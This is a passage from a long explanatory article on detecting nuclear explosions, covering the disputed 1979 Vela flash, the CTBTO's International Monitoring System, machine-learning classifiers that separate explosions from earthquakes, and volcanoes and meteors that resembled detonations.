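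The 12 explosions were also old, with the most recent complete record made seven years before the disputed flash. From July 1972 until March 1978, a memory fault made Vela 6911 lose everything after about the first 30 milliseconds of each record. The satellite detected one confirmed explosion between the end of the fault and the disputed flash, but it was too weak to trigger the less sensitive bhangmeter. Wright and De Geer criticise the panel for leaving the memory fault out of its report, although secrecy rules may have prevented the panel from publishing some information.

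The panel had considered stray background light late in its meetings and thought it an unlikely cause, but gave no detailed reason. Laser tests supported its view that the bhangmeters were working normally. However, the laser pulses lasted only about a millisecond and had a single peak, so the tests could not show how the satellite would record the long second pulse of a nuclear explosion.

The explanation still has a gap because the unusual background appeared in tests after the event, and nobody can show that it was present during the flash. Mauth thought that correcting for the background would make the two records consistent, but no published analysis has made the correction and shown that the records then match.

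The nuclear explanation can account for the slow first pulse only by assuming that the bomb sat inside several tonnes of other material, perhaps on a barge. Scientists at the weapons laboratories could reproduce the pulse this way. In one calculation, 8,000 kg of material around a 2-kiloton bomb delays the first peak to almost 0.3 milliseconds, close to the recorded time, without moving the minimum or the second peak. The result depends heavily on the material. With 100 tonnes of sea water around a 1-kiloton bomb, the first pulse disappears. No test data exist for a small bomb surrounded by so much mass, so the fit shows that a nuclear explosion could have produced the signal but is weak evidence that one did.

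### Evidence from the sea, the upper atmosphere and sheep

The Naval Research Laboratory examined recordings from underwater microphones for sound from an explosion. The laboratory sent its report, about 300 pages long, to the White House on 30 June 1980. The report is still secret, but a declassified letter from the laboratory's director, Alan Berman, summarises some results. Three hydrophones recorded matching signals at a time that fitted an explosion in the satellite's field of view. The signals were at least 22 decibels above the noise in a narrow band, or about 160 times the noise power. Some of the sound had apparently reflected off the coast of Antarctica, which could help locate the source.

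The underwater sounds could be the strongest evidence of a nuclear explosion, because a fault in the satellite or an impact on it cannot make a sound in the ocean. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that some of the signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea, and he called the Ruina report a "white-wash". Garwin wishes the panel had had the Navy report. He thinks the timing of the sounds could be decisive, but only if outsiders can examine the data. He points to a recording that experts once thought contained the gunshots that killed President Kennedy. A committee he served on showed that it did not contain them.

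It is also unclear how an explosion above the water could put enough sound into it for the hydrophones to detect. Garwin cites a 1994 simulation in which about 1.5 per cent of the energy of a surface explosion becomes downward motion in the water. For a 2-kiloton bomb, that is equivalent to 30 tonnes of TNT. The simulation does not show how much of that energy would have travelled thousands of kilometres to the hydrophones.

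The evidence from the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, is weaker. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico recorded a disturbance moving north through it at a speed consistent with a nuclear explosion. Analysts put the probability of such a coincidence at no more than 1 in 50. The scientists who recorded the disturbance never claimed a definite connection to the flash, and the Navy researchers thought there was none. Garwin recalls explaining to a Los Alamos briefer that the briefer had misinterpreted the difference in arrival times.

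A 1-in-50 coincidence is also weaker evidence when investigators have searched many kinds of data. If they check 50 independent records that each have a 1-in-50 chance of a misleading match, the chance of at least one match is about 64 per cent. Garwin similarly complains that a Defense Intelligence Agency representative used a method that would have counted any accumulation of random data as support for an explosion.

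The third piece of evidence came from Lester Van Middlesworth, an American researcher who measured radioactivity in sheep thyroids. He found iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in animals slaughtered in south-eastern Australia in October and November 1979. Thyroids collect iodine, so grazing sheep can concentrate a faint trace of fallout. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, and when Van Middlesworth measured the samples again in August 1980, the signal had gone, as expected if iodine-131 had caused it.

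Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the Ruina panel, dismissed the thyroid measurements because he had found the laboratory's detector unshielded and easily disturbed by passers-by. De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a companion paper to their study of the flash, reply that he had looked at the wrong instrument. The detector used for the thyroids was shielded by four inches of lead. De Geer and Wright conclude that the iodine and the underwater sounds support a small nuclear test as a plausible explanation.

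Iodine-131 can also come from reactors or medical waste, so its presence alone does not prove that a bomb exploded. American aircraft searched for radioactive debris in one of the largest air-sampling operations in years, and CIA staff collected leaves in nearby countries, but neither found any. This makes a test less likely but does not rule it out, because a small explosion in a remote, stormy area might leave little to find.

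On the public evidence, a small nuclear explosion is more likely than debris from a meteoroid. An explosion would account for the timing of both pulses and the agreement between the sensors on the first. It requires only that the satellite had an early instance of the background disturbances it later showed. The meteoroid explanation requires debris to produce a bomb-like signal by chance, through a process that nobody has modelled successfully. Even if that explanation is wrong, the cause could be something non-nuclear that nobody has considered, and the evidence from outside the satellite is too weak or too secret to rule that out. According to Cohen and Burr, who reported on a 2019 conference of former officials, the US government agencies never agreed on the cause.

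### What remains classified

The Navy report is the most important missing document. The government has also withheld much of a 1982 Los Alamos model of the explosion and the findings of a CIA advisory panel under Donald Kerr, who reportedly said that the panel's members "had no doubt it was a bomb". In 2019 Garwin noted that the full Ruina report was still unavailable. He also defended the Ruina panel against the charge of political bias, writing that its members would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

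Only a few complete zoo records are public, so outsiders cannot check how unusual the 1979 flash was. A record of China's atmospheric test of 16 October 1980 might also be useful, but the public does not know whether Vela 6911 detected that test. If it did, and the readings from its two bhangmeters differed on the second pulse as they did in 1979, the panel's main argument would be much weaker.

### An event outside the reference set

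Before the disputed flash, the rule that a double flash means a nuclear explosion had been right 41 times out of 41. That record does not rule out a failure rate as high as 7 per cent, because a rule that failed that often would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 41 cases right in a row. One signal with a non-nuclear cause had also come close to breaking the rule, with several pulses and a first rise like that of a nuclear flash. Analysts had left it out of the zoo of unexplained signals because they could explain it.

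The rule's reliability also depends on how often countries test nuclear weapons. Suppose that something other than a bomb produces a convincing double flash once every 20 years. If countries carry out four detectable tests a year, about 99 per cent of double flashes are nuclear. If they carry out one every ten years, the figure is about 67 per cent. If there are no tests and a nuclear explosion occurs once in 1,000 years, it is about 2 per cent.

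The 1979 flash satisfied the rule but did not fully resemble either the confirmed explosions or the zoo. A classifier that must choose between two categories can give such an event a misleadingly high probability of belonging to one of them. Suppose a signal with these features has a probability of one in a million among explosions and one in 100 million among zoo events. If the two categories are equally common, the classifier will give a 99 per cent probability of an explosion, because it only compares the two and does not account for how rare the signal would be in both.

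A separate test for unfamiliar events can reveal the problem. *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring* (Koermer, Carmichael and Williams, 2025) describes a Los Alamos classifier, developed mainly with seismic data, that includes such a test. The classifier calculates the probability of each known category and checks whether the new event is typical of its training events. This check needs enough examples to establish what is typical. With one satellite's records of 12 explosions, all at least seven years old, it could not have shown whether the mismatch came from a new kind of event or an ageing sensor.

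The check would also pass the difficult cases to people. Those who studied the 1979 signal had months and still disagreed, whereas officers who must confirm a detonation during an attack have minutes. Records from other satellites would help these officers more than a better analysis of one satellite's signal, and the GPS network should usually provide such records.

Engineers training a classifier on the Vela archive must decide how to treat the 1979 signal. If they label it an explosion, the classifier will learn to tolerate disagreement between sensors. If they label it a false alarm, the classifier may reject a real explosion because a worn-out sensor distorted the signal. If they leave it out, they avoid a doubtful label but lose the most instructive example.

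No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since October 1980, so no detector now in orbit has recorded a real nuclear flash. Engineers must test the detectors with lasers, lightning, simulations and records from older instruments. These tests may miss a fault that appears only during a long nuclear flash, as the laser tests of Vela 6911 may have done.

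## How ground networks classify explosions and natural events

Investigators of the 1979 flash had to look for supporting evidence in hydrophone recordings, a radio telescope's data and sheep thyroids. The test-ban treaty provides for a permanent network to do this work, the International Monitoring System, which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the complete system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations had been certified by the end of 2025.

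Member states use data from the network's stations to verify compliance with the treaty (CTBTO, 2025). The network is not used to make launch decisions. Its first automatic list of events comes out at least an hour after the events themselves, by which time an intercontinental missile launched at the same moment would already have landed. The network operates provisionally because the treaty is not yet in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

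### What the stations record

The four technologies differ greatly in speed. The last column below gives rough travel times from an explosion to a station 3,000 km away.

| Technology | Stations certified, of planned total | What they record | Travel time over 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 155 of 170 | Vibrations in the ground | About 6 minutes |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 of 11 | Sound in the ocean | About 33 minutes |
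| Infrasound | 54 of 60 | Very low sound in the air | Just under 3 hours |
| Radionuclide | 73 of 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | About 3.5 days in a wind of 10 metres per second |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels very far in seawater. Six use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations on islands, where sound from the sea passes into the rock. An infrasound station has several sensitive barometers spaced apart, and the order in which a wave reaches them shows which direction it came from.

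Radionuclide stations are slow even after air from an event reaches them. A particle station draws air through a filter for a day. The filter then sits for up to another day while natural radioactivity decays, and the measurement takes about a day more. The network also monitors xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test when particles stay trapped. Of the 40 planned xenon systems, 26 had been certified by the end of 2025.

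The CTBTO says the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The seismic evidence came quickly, but for most of the tests the stations found no xenon that analysts could firmly link to the explosion. A station in Japan detected such xenon 55 days after the February 2013 test.

### From a vibration to a reviewed bulletin

At the data centre in Vienna, software compares the average strength of each seismic signal over a few seconds with its average over a longer period. If the short-term average rises sharply relative to the longer one, the software records a detection, with its time, strength and direction. A program called Global Association then searches a grid covering the Earth for places where a single event could have caused several of the detections.

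Like missile-tracking software, this program can join unrelated detections into an event that never happened, or fail to join the detections of a real one. Ali and Alamneh studied the centre's bulletins and say the program makes both mistakes.

The centre issues three automatic lists, each with more data than the last. Graham and Le Bras report in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* that the lists run one and a half, four and six hours behind real time. The first uses data from the main seismic stations and the hydroacoustic stations. The later lists add infrasound data, which takes longer to arrive, and data from auxiliary seismic stations.

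Analysts then go through the third list. They correct arrival times, add detections the software missed, delete false events and separate events it merged. They also search the recordings for events missing from the list. An event enters the Late Event Bulletin if at least three seismic stations, two infrasound stations or two hydroacoustic stations detected it. The Reviewed Event Bulletin has a stricter standard, which includes detections at three primary stations. During provisional operation, the centre aims to publish this bulletin within about ten days.

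Ali and Alamneh counted about 1.02 million events in the Late Event Bulletin for 2000 to 2024. The reviewed bulletin had 815,000, or roughly 90 a day. A lower standard for including events would let in smaller explosions, but the number of earthquakes rises about tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and analysts would have to review them all.

The centre can screen out events that look natural, but it leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

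### How an explosion differs from an earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions. This produces mainly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, one side of a fault slides past the other, which also produces strong shear waves that move the ground sideways. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore suggests an explosion.

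The ratio is only a moderate guide at a single station, because some compressional waves turn into shear waves on the way. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, measured it on thousands of records of small events. On its own, the ratio had an area under the curve of 0.872, which is the chance that a randomly chosen explosion record looks more like an explosion than a randomly chosen earthquake record does. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratio over many stations improves the classification.

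For larger events, analysts compare two magnitudes. They calculate the body-wave magnitude from compressional waves with a period of about one second, which travel through the Earth's interior, and the surface-wave magnitude from slow waves with a period of about 20 seconds, which travel along the surface. An earthquake releases its energy over a larger area and a longer time than an explosion, so it produces stronger surface waves for the same body-wave magnitude.

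Analysts still have to decide where to draw the line between explosions and earthquakes. North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests produced rather strong surface waves for explosions and fell uncomfortably close to the line then in use. In 2012, Neil Selby and colleagues proposed a more cautious line, which classifies an event as an earthquake only if its surface-wave magnitude is above its body-wave magnitude minus 0.64. An event with a body-wave magnitude of 4.5 would need a surface-wave magnitude above 3.86.

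Depth is simpler to interpret, since nobody can place a bomb 50 km underground. The direction of the ground's first movement can also help, because an explosion pushes the ground away from itself at every station, while an earthquake pushes it away at some stations and pulls it closer at others. Both clues are often unavailable for small events.

The signal's duration and frequency are less dependable clues. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific Northwest*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) describe the region's explosion signals as having long tails and most of their energy at 1 to 3 hertz, while its earthquake signals have relatively more energy above 5 hertz. Most of these explosions are probably quarry blasts near the surface, so a deeply buried nuclear test might look different. Kong and colleagues discuss a related clue, the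 difference between a magnitude based on the signal's strength and one based on its duration. This difference mainly separates shallow events from deep ones, so a shallow earthquake could still resemble an explosion.

None of these features reliably separates a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. To tell them apart, analysts need fission products, the radioactive atoms that form when uranium or plutonium splits. Some of these, such as iodine-131 and xenon, can also come from reactors, so analysts compare several forms of xenon. A bomb makes them all at once, while a reactor builds up the longer-lived ones over months. The comparison gets harder as the xenon decays. After four days, about 59 per cent of the xenon-133 remains, but less than 0.1 per cent of the xenon-135.

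### Estimating yield from infrasound

A larger explosion in the air pushes aside a larger volume of it, which produces a longer wave. The period, the time between one peak of pressure and the next, therefore indicates how much energy the explosion released. The Air Force Technical Applications Center derived a formula from atmospheric nuclear tests, and Douglas ReVelle, an American specialist on meteors, published it in 1997. For energies up to about 200 kilotons, it amounts to:

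energy in kilotons = 0.0053 × P^3.34

P is the period in seconds where the signal is strongest. A period of 5 seconds gives about 1.1 kilotons.

Small errors in the period cause large errors in the energy estimate because the formula raises the period to a power above three. Winds and temperature layers distort the wave differently on each path, so some stations might record a period of 4 seconds and others 6. The estimates would then run from 0.5 to 2.1 kilotons, a factor of four. The height of the explosion adds uncertainty, since a given energy produces a wave with a longer period in thin air. Averaging over many stations reduces the effect of the different paths but not the effect of an unknown height.

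The formula also assumes that analysts already know the event was something like an explosion. A meteor can also produce a period of 5 seconds, so the period indicates an event's size much better than its cause.

### NET-VISA and the search for missed events

NET-VISA is a program that the test-ban organisation developed with academic specialists in machine learning to do the same job as Global Association. It groups detections that belong to the same event but does not determine whether the event was an explosion. It takes detections from seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations and produces a list of events, each with its time, place, depth, magnitude and associated detections.

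NET-VISA uses a statistical model of how events produce detections. The model includes how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance, how much measured times and directions usually differ from the true ones, and how often each station records a false detection. The program proposes a possible event, tries assigning different detections to it, and adjusts its place, time and size to improve the fit. It then scores the event by combining the likelihood ratio of the detections with the rarity of such an event, and discards any event that scores below 1.

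For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 probability that an event of the proposed kind occurs and produces the three expected detections, and a 1 in 10 million probability that three false detections line up the same way by chance. The score is the ratio of the two, 100, so the event is kept.

The developers based their map of where events occur on ten years of known earthquakes. Because a government might test a bomb somewhere without earthquakes, they gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. An explosion in a quiet region still needs stronger evidence than an earthquake on a busy fault. This helps reduce false events but makes it harder to detect nuclear tests in quiet regions, which the network mainly exists to do.

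In tests against analyst-reviewed bulletins, NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association and found some that the analysts had missed. The effect on the final product is much smaller because analysts were already finding by hand many of the events that Global Association missed. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, found that using NET-VISA alongside the older program added about 4.6 per cent to the Late Event Bulletin.

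The data centre has been cautious about relying on NET-VISA. Since January 2018, analysts have first reviewed the list from the older program, Global Association, and then looked at the additional events that NET-VISA proposes. Le Bras, who led much of the work at the centre, said NET-VISA would replace Global Association only if there was sufficient confidence in it. Reviewing both lists adds detections without losing any that Global Association would have found, but it gives analysts more work.

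NET-VISA cannot recover a wave that the earlier software missed. A research version called SIGVISA avoids this problem by working directly from the recorded vibrations. In the tests in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), it found many more small events with the same proportion of false ones and cut the average location error by a factor of four.

### The Event Categorization Matrix

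After analysts locate an event, they can use a separate program, the Event Categorization Matrix, to help decide what it was. The program uses several discriminants to compare the event with past explosions, shallow earthquakes and deep earthquakes. For each category, it estimates the average of each discriminant, how much each one varies and how they vary together.

The classic version can learn only from events that have a measurement for every discriminant. Koermer and colleagues had records of 280 real events, including 155 explosions, but only 25 of the events had all five discriminants. Their Bayesian version can learn from the rest by drawing thousands of plausible values for each missing measurement. They split the events at random into training and test sets 250 times and averaged the results.

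| Version | Accuracy | Explosions missed | Natural events called explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 71 per cent | 51 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Bayesian, complete records only | 75 per cent | 41 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Bayesian, all records | 85 per cent | 12 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Bayesian, all records, with a missed explosion counted as twice as bad | 85 per cent | 9 per cent | 24 per cent |

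The more accurate version is not better for every purpose. If a network recorded 90 natural events a day, that version, with its 18 per cent error rate, would misclassify about 16 of them as explosions, while the classic version would misclassify about one. But the classic version would miss half of the real explosions. These rates come from a small collection of historical events, so they might not hold for the daily bulletin.

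The last row applies the same rule as the threshold for acting on a missile warning. If missing an explosion is twice as bad as reporting a false one, the program should report an explosion whenever its probability is above one in three. One advantage is that users have to state how they weigh the two errors.

When the program has to choose only between "detonation" and "not a detonation", its check for unfamiliar events could make it classify a new kind of bomb test as a natural event. The program applies the check to events it has provisionally called detonations, and changes its answer to "not a detonation" if an event is too unlike past explosions. When it sorts events into all the categories, it instead labels such an event an outlier, which is safer because a person can then examine it. Koermer and colleagues tested no events from outside the three categories, so their results do not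 measure how well either approach would work.

The method was also designed to combine ground and satellite data. This combination was tested only on artificial data, on which the Bayesian version reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten discriminants.

### Deep networks with physical features

A deep network, which has many thousands of adjustable weights, can classify events from the recorded vibrations without seismologists first choosing the discriminants. This can reveal patterns they have overlooked, but the network may also learn peculiarities of one region's rocks and stations.

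Kong and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by combining a deep network with the ratio of compressional to shear waves. Their model takes 50 seconds of ground motion from one station, along with the ratio for the same record, and estimates the probability that the event was an explosion rather than an earthquake. The data came from four regions of the western United States, including Nevada and the area around Mount St Helens, and all the explosions were chemical.

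When the test records came from the same regions as the training records, the network scored 0.99 with or without the ratio. The team then trained it on three regions and tested it on the fourth. The network alone did much worse on this test, while the ratio alone did only slightly worse. Combining the two worked best in all four regions. This is good evidence that a physical measurement can help a network in unfamiliar places, although four regions in one country are a limited test.

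The team's 178,059 explosion records came from only 90 explosions, so the amount of independent data was also smaller than it looks. Many stations recorded each explosion, and the team used each record about 21 times with different starting points. A random split can put records of the same explosion in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier. Testing on a region left out of training avoids this.

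### What an accuracy of 93.5 per cent means

*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (Kassa and Dugda, 2025) reports 93.5 per cent accuracy over seven types of event for its best program, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Kharita and colleagues report 92 to 94 per cent for their best neural networks over four types: earthquakes, explosions, background noise and "surface events" such as rockfalls and avalanches. Such studies report similar headline figures from very different tests.

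| Study | Headline result | Nuclear explosions in the data | Tested on new regions? | Treatment of an event of no known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koermer and colleagues | 85 per cent accuracy | Many, grouped with conventional explosions | No | Can reject it as unfamiliar, but without a test of this |
| Kong and colleagues | Area under the curve of 0.99 | None | Yes, with weaker results | Must call it an explosion or an earthquake |
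| Kassa and Dugda | 93.5 per cent accuracy | 160 of 460 events | No | Must choose one of seven types |
| Kharita and colleagues | 92 to 94 per cent accuracy | None | Yes, but only for surface events | Must choose one of four types |

Kassa and Dugda's test set had 138 events, so an accuracy of 93.5 per cent means the program made nine mistakes. It identified all the nuclear explosions, but there were only about 50 of them, too few to rule out a failure rate of 6 per cent. There were only two collapses and two damaging earthquakes, and the program got one of each right.

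A more serious problem is that a program could identify many of the nuclear tests from their place and date alone, without learning anything about how a nuclear explosion shakes the ground. The dataset contains no recordings of ground motion, only attributes of each event, including its latitude, longitude and date. All the events come from one part of the western United States, where American nuclear tests took place at a known site and ended in 1992. The dataset also includes catalogue numbers, which could reveal an event's type if someone numbered similar events together.

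One of the weaker results came from a program called a support vector machine, which scored 34.7 per cent. Labelling every event a nuclear explosion would have scored about the same, because nuclear explosions make up 34.8 per cent of the dataset.

The random forest may be useful for sorting an old catalogue of events from this region. But its accuracy is very weak evidence that it would correctly classify a nuclear test in another country, because the coordinates would be unlike any in its training data.

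### Class imbalance in the Pacific Northwest

Kharita and colleagues had much more data, about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events. Earthquakes made up 90 per cent of the labeled records. As with missile tracks, a program could score well by always choosing the most common type, so the team trained and tested its networks on equal numbers of each type.

Testing on equal numbers of each event type makes programs easier to compare, but it doesn't show how often a report of an explosion would be wrong in daily use. On the balanced test, at least 90 per cent of the records that the best networks classified as explosions were explosions. The team also ran its preferred network on a much less balanced set of 33,719 earthquakes, 3,490 explosions and 769 surface events, which it had kept out of training. The network correctly classified 87 per cent of the earthquakes and 84 per cent of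 the explosions.

Despite those high rates, the network misclassified 4,528 earthquakes, most of them as explosions, and correctly identified only about 2,900 explosions. Even without counting other event types mistaken for explosions, at most 56 per cent of the events it called explosions had that label in the catalogue. The figure could be as low as 39 per cent if it called all the misclassified earthquakes explosions. The same base-rate effect makes most satellite alarms false.

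Some of the network's apparent mistakes were errors in the catalogue. Senior analysts examined up to 50 events that were catalogued as earthquakes but that the network had confidently classified as something else, and they agreed that nine were explosions. They also reviewed 17 catalogued explosions that the network had confidently rejected at several stations. They unanimously identified five as earthquakes and four as explosions. Several of the rest resembled deep volcanic tremors, which were not in the training data. The network could not label these correctly, but it still classified them with high confidence.

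Kharita and colleagues also trained simpler programs on features such as the hour of the day, which was one of the most useful. Quarries blast during working hours, so using the hour is reasonable for this region. Relying on it in test-ban monitoring could do harm, because a government that wanted to hide a test could choose when to conduct it.

### Classifying infrasound

Infrasound is the most relevant of the three wave technologies for explosions in the atmosphere, but none of the four studies in the table used it to classify real events. Changing winds make infrasound signals harder to classify because they can cause two similar explosions to produce very different signals at the same station.

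NET-VISA uses infrasound only to find events, not to identify their cause. It includes a model of clutter, meant to stop it from forming events out of long-lasting local sources of sound. In 2019, its infrasound statistics were still fixed and based on a single year of recordings, while the centre updated most of the seismic statistics every week.

Some versions of the Event Categorization Matrix use infrasound arrivals as an extra discriminant, according to Koermer and colleagues. These arrivals could help separate a blast near the surface from a deep earthquake, which sends little sound into the air. They would help less in distinguishing a blast from a volcanic eruption or a meteor, which can also produce strong infrasound.

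## Volcanoes, meteors, lightning and chemical explosions that resembled detonations

A nuclear explosion in the air gives off light, radio waves, sound, tremors and radioactive debris. Volcanoes, meteors, lightning and chemical explosions each produce some of the same signals, so data from a sensor that records only one of them may not be enough to identify the cause. Such resemblances are common, but there is no public record of a government reporting any of the events below as a nuclear explosion, although frightened residents, and in one case a president, suspected an attack.

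### Volcanic eruptions

Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai, an underwater volcano about 65 km north of Tonga's main island, exploded on 15 January 2022 after seawater mixed with its magma. All 53 infrasound stations then operating in the test-ban network recorded the eruption. *IMS observations of infrasound and acoustic-gravity waves* (Vergoz, Hupe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the largest event those stations had ever recorded.

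The most striking signal was a Lamb wave, a pressure wave that travels along the Earth's surface at about 310 metres per second. Its period was more than half an hour. Between 2,000 and 10,000 km away, it changed the air pressure by up to 5 hectopascals, compared with 2 hectopascals for the largest nuclear test, a Soviet bomb of more than 50 megatons in 1961. Shorter infrasound waves circled the Earth up to eight times.

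The eruption also produced seismic waves like those of an explosion. Seismologists who later ran the standard test-ban analysis found that the main event, at 04:15 Greenwich time, had pushed outwards in all directions. That ruled out an ordinary earthquake and, in a treaty investigation, would have made the event more suspicious. They thought it would have been hard to identify the event as a volcanic eruption from this analysis alone.

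Comparing magnitudes gives the opposite answer. The network's bulletin put the body-wave magnitude at 4.2, while the surface-wave magnitude was about 6.0. Under Selby and colleagues' cautious threshold, an event with that body-wave magnitude counts as an earthquake if its surface-wave magnitude is above 3.56. The eruption would therefore have been classified as natural by a wide margin, although it was not an earthquake.

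The sequence of events was a better clue. A small explosion came at 04:01 and the main one at 04:15. At 04:18 there was another event of similar strength, in which the ground moved inwards. This last event was probably the volcano's crater collapsing, since surveys later found the crater floor about 700 metres deeper. Activity continued for about two hours, whereas a bomb releases its energy almost instantly. The sequence isn't conclusive either, because a government could set off several explosions close together to disguise a secret test.

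The network found no fission products that it could link to the eruption. Wind models indicate that air from the area should have reached a station in Fiji in time for its sample of 18 to 19 January. That station could have detected less than one ten-thousandth of the radioactivity released by a 1-kiloton bomb, so it would almost certainly have picked up a nuclear explosion in the open air.

How quickly the eruption could be identified depended on the data available. Weather-satellite images showed an ash cloud that grew to 600 km across within two hours. The Lamb wave took about 100 minutes to reach the nearest infrasound station, in New Caledonia, and the radioactive evidence took days to arrive. No authority is known to have mistaken the eruption for a bomb. Satellite images had shown the island growing since December, and the infrasound network had recorded earlier activity.

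A small eruption in deep water would be harder to identify. Gas bubbles shape the sound of both underwater explosions and eruptions, so the two can have similar frequencies. There may also be no ash cloud to photograph.

### Why the energy estimates for Hunga differ so much

Estimates of the energy of the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Michigan Public (2022) reported an early NASA figure for the energy needed to destroy the island. *Energetic output of the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption* (Diaz and Rigby, 2022) compared the pressure at different distances with that from other explosions. Guinness World Records' *Most powerful volcanic eruption recorded with modern equipment* cites a 2023 study that used tsunami simulations.

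| Basis of the estimate | Energy in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Body-wave magnitudes in different catalogues | Under 1 to 50 kilotons |
| Magnitude from modelling the ground motion | About 300 kilotons |
| Energy needed to destroy the island (NASA) | 6 to 10 megatons |
| Tsunami simulations and surveys | 15 megatons |
| Air pressure at different distances (Diaz and Rigby) | 61 megatons |
| Size and period of the Lamb wave (Vergoz and colleagues) | 100 to 200 megatons |

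Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Seismic formulas are based on the energy that enters the ground and are designed for buried explosions, which transfer their energy efficiently. They would be just as misleading for a bomb in the air. The Soviet test of 1961 had a body-wave magnitude of 5.0, which would suggest a yield of about 10 kilotons, roughly 1/5,000 of the actual yield.

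The infrasound formula in the previous section would instead overestimate the eruption's yield. Entering the Lamb wave's period of 2,000 seconds would give about 560,000 megatons, but the formula does not apply to waves this long or to an eruption that lasted for hours.

### Meteors

A bolide is a meteor that explodes or flares brightly in the atmosphere. On 15 February 2013, one about the size of a house exploded 22.5 km above Russia's Chelyabinsk region. NASA put its energy at 440 kilotons, nearly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The blast broke windows over more than 500 square kilometres and injured over 1,600 people, mostly through flying glass, according to ETV Bharat's *Meteor Crashing Towards Earth Explodes Over The US* (2026).

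A large exploding meteor and a nuclear airburst both produce an intense flash, a shock wave and infrasound, but their light behaves differently. The light of a 1-kiloton bomb reaches its second peak after about 42 milliseconds and comes from one place. A meteor glows for seconds along a path of tens of kilometres. One that exploded over Ohio in March 2026 travelled 55 km in almost three seconds after observers first sighted it.

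Meteors are also faster than warheads. Anything that falls to Earth from deep space arrives at 11 km per second or more, while the warhead of an intercontinental missile travels at about 7 km per second. A meteor leaves no fission products and emits no gamma rays that could create a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

A detailed satellite recording of the flash can be enough to identify a meteor within seconds, though people may need longer to check the result. Infrasound takes hours to reach stations thousands of kilometres away. No authority is known to have mistaken the Chelyabinsk meteor for a nuclear explosion. It fell in daylight, and drivers' dashboard cameras filmed it crossing the sky.

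### Could the bolide of June 2002 have started a war?

On 6 June 2002, while India and Pakistan were close to war, US warning satellites detected a bright flash over the Mediterranean between Libya and Crete. A month later Brigadier General Simon Worden, deputy director for operations at US Space Command, said the same flash over Delhi or Islamabad could have started a nuclear war. In *Military Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object (NEO) Threat* (2002), Worden argued that neither country had sensors that could tell a meteor from a bomb. He was giving his own opinion, not the Pentagon's. The Acronym Institute reports that he later repeated the warning to a congressional subcommittee.

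The explosion was large enough to cause alarm. Worden compared it to the Hiroshima bomb. Spaceflight Now's *Panel* gives 20 kilotons, while other reports give 12. Worden also said that a meteor at the same latitude a few hours earlier could have hit the subcontinent, which is only partly right. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a meteor on the same course about three and a half hours earlier would have exploded near Islamabad, but Delhi is about 600 km too far south.

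A meteor of this size is also unlikely to explode over India or Pakistan during a crisis. The two countries together cover about 0.8 per cent of the Earth's surface. If one such meteor arrives somewhere each year, one would explode over either country about every 125 years. The chance of this happening during a two-month crisis is about 1 in 750.

The officers' likely reaction is the hardest part to judge. Neither country had warning satellites in 2002, so Worden was probably right about the sensors, but he offered no evidence that the armed forces would have assumed an attack. He said the shock wave would have rattled a ship directly below and perhaps caused minor damage. Officers in Islamabad would soon have learned that the city had not been destroyed. Analysts also generally believed that both countries stored their warheads separately from their missiles and aircraft, which does not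 fit Worden's description of "hair-trigger" militaries.

Officers could still have drawn the wrong conclusion. If they feared a high-altitude nuclear explosion, as Russian planners did in 1995, the lack of damage on the ground would not have reassured them.

Worden was also arguing for a new asteroid-warning office in Cheyenne Mountain, with a staff of fewer than ten, so he had a reason to stress the danger. In a reply published with the speech, the astronomer David Morrison doubted two other large impacts that Worden mentioned. There were only scattered human reports of one, without physical evidence, and Morrison had never heard of the other. But he shared Worden's concern about mistaking meteors for bombs and agreed that the United States should release its data faster.

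Worden's case is strongest on access to data. SpaceNews reports that US officials quickly identified the meteor, but scientists usually had to wait several weeks for such data. In a crisis, India and Pakistan would have needed Washington to call and tell them that the explosion was a meteor, and they would have had to believe what they were told.

A meteor on 23 December 2020 came closer to Worden's scenario. It released about 9.5 kilotons of energy over the border between Tibet and Qinghai province in China, a few hundred kilometres from India. Indian and Chinese troops had fought a deadly clash on their disputed border that June and were still facing each other there. No public report suggests that either government suspected a nuclear explosion. This is only weak evidence against Worden, because few people live in the area and both governments would probably have kept an alert secret.

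### Meteors in 2026

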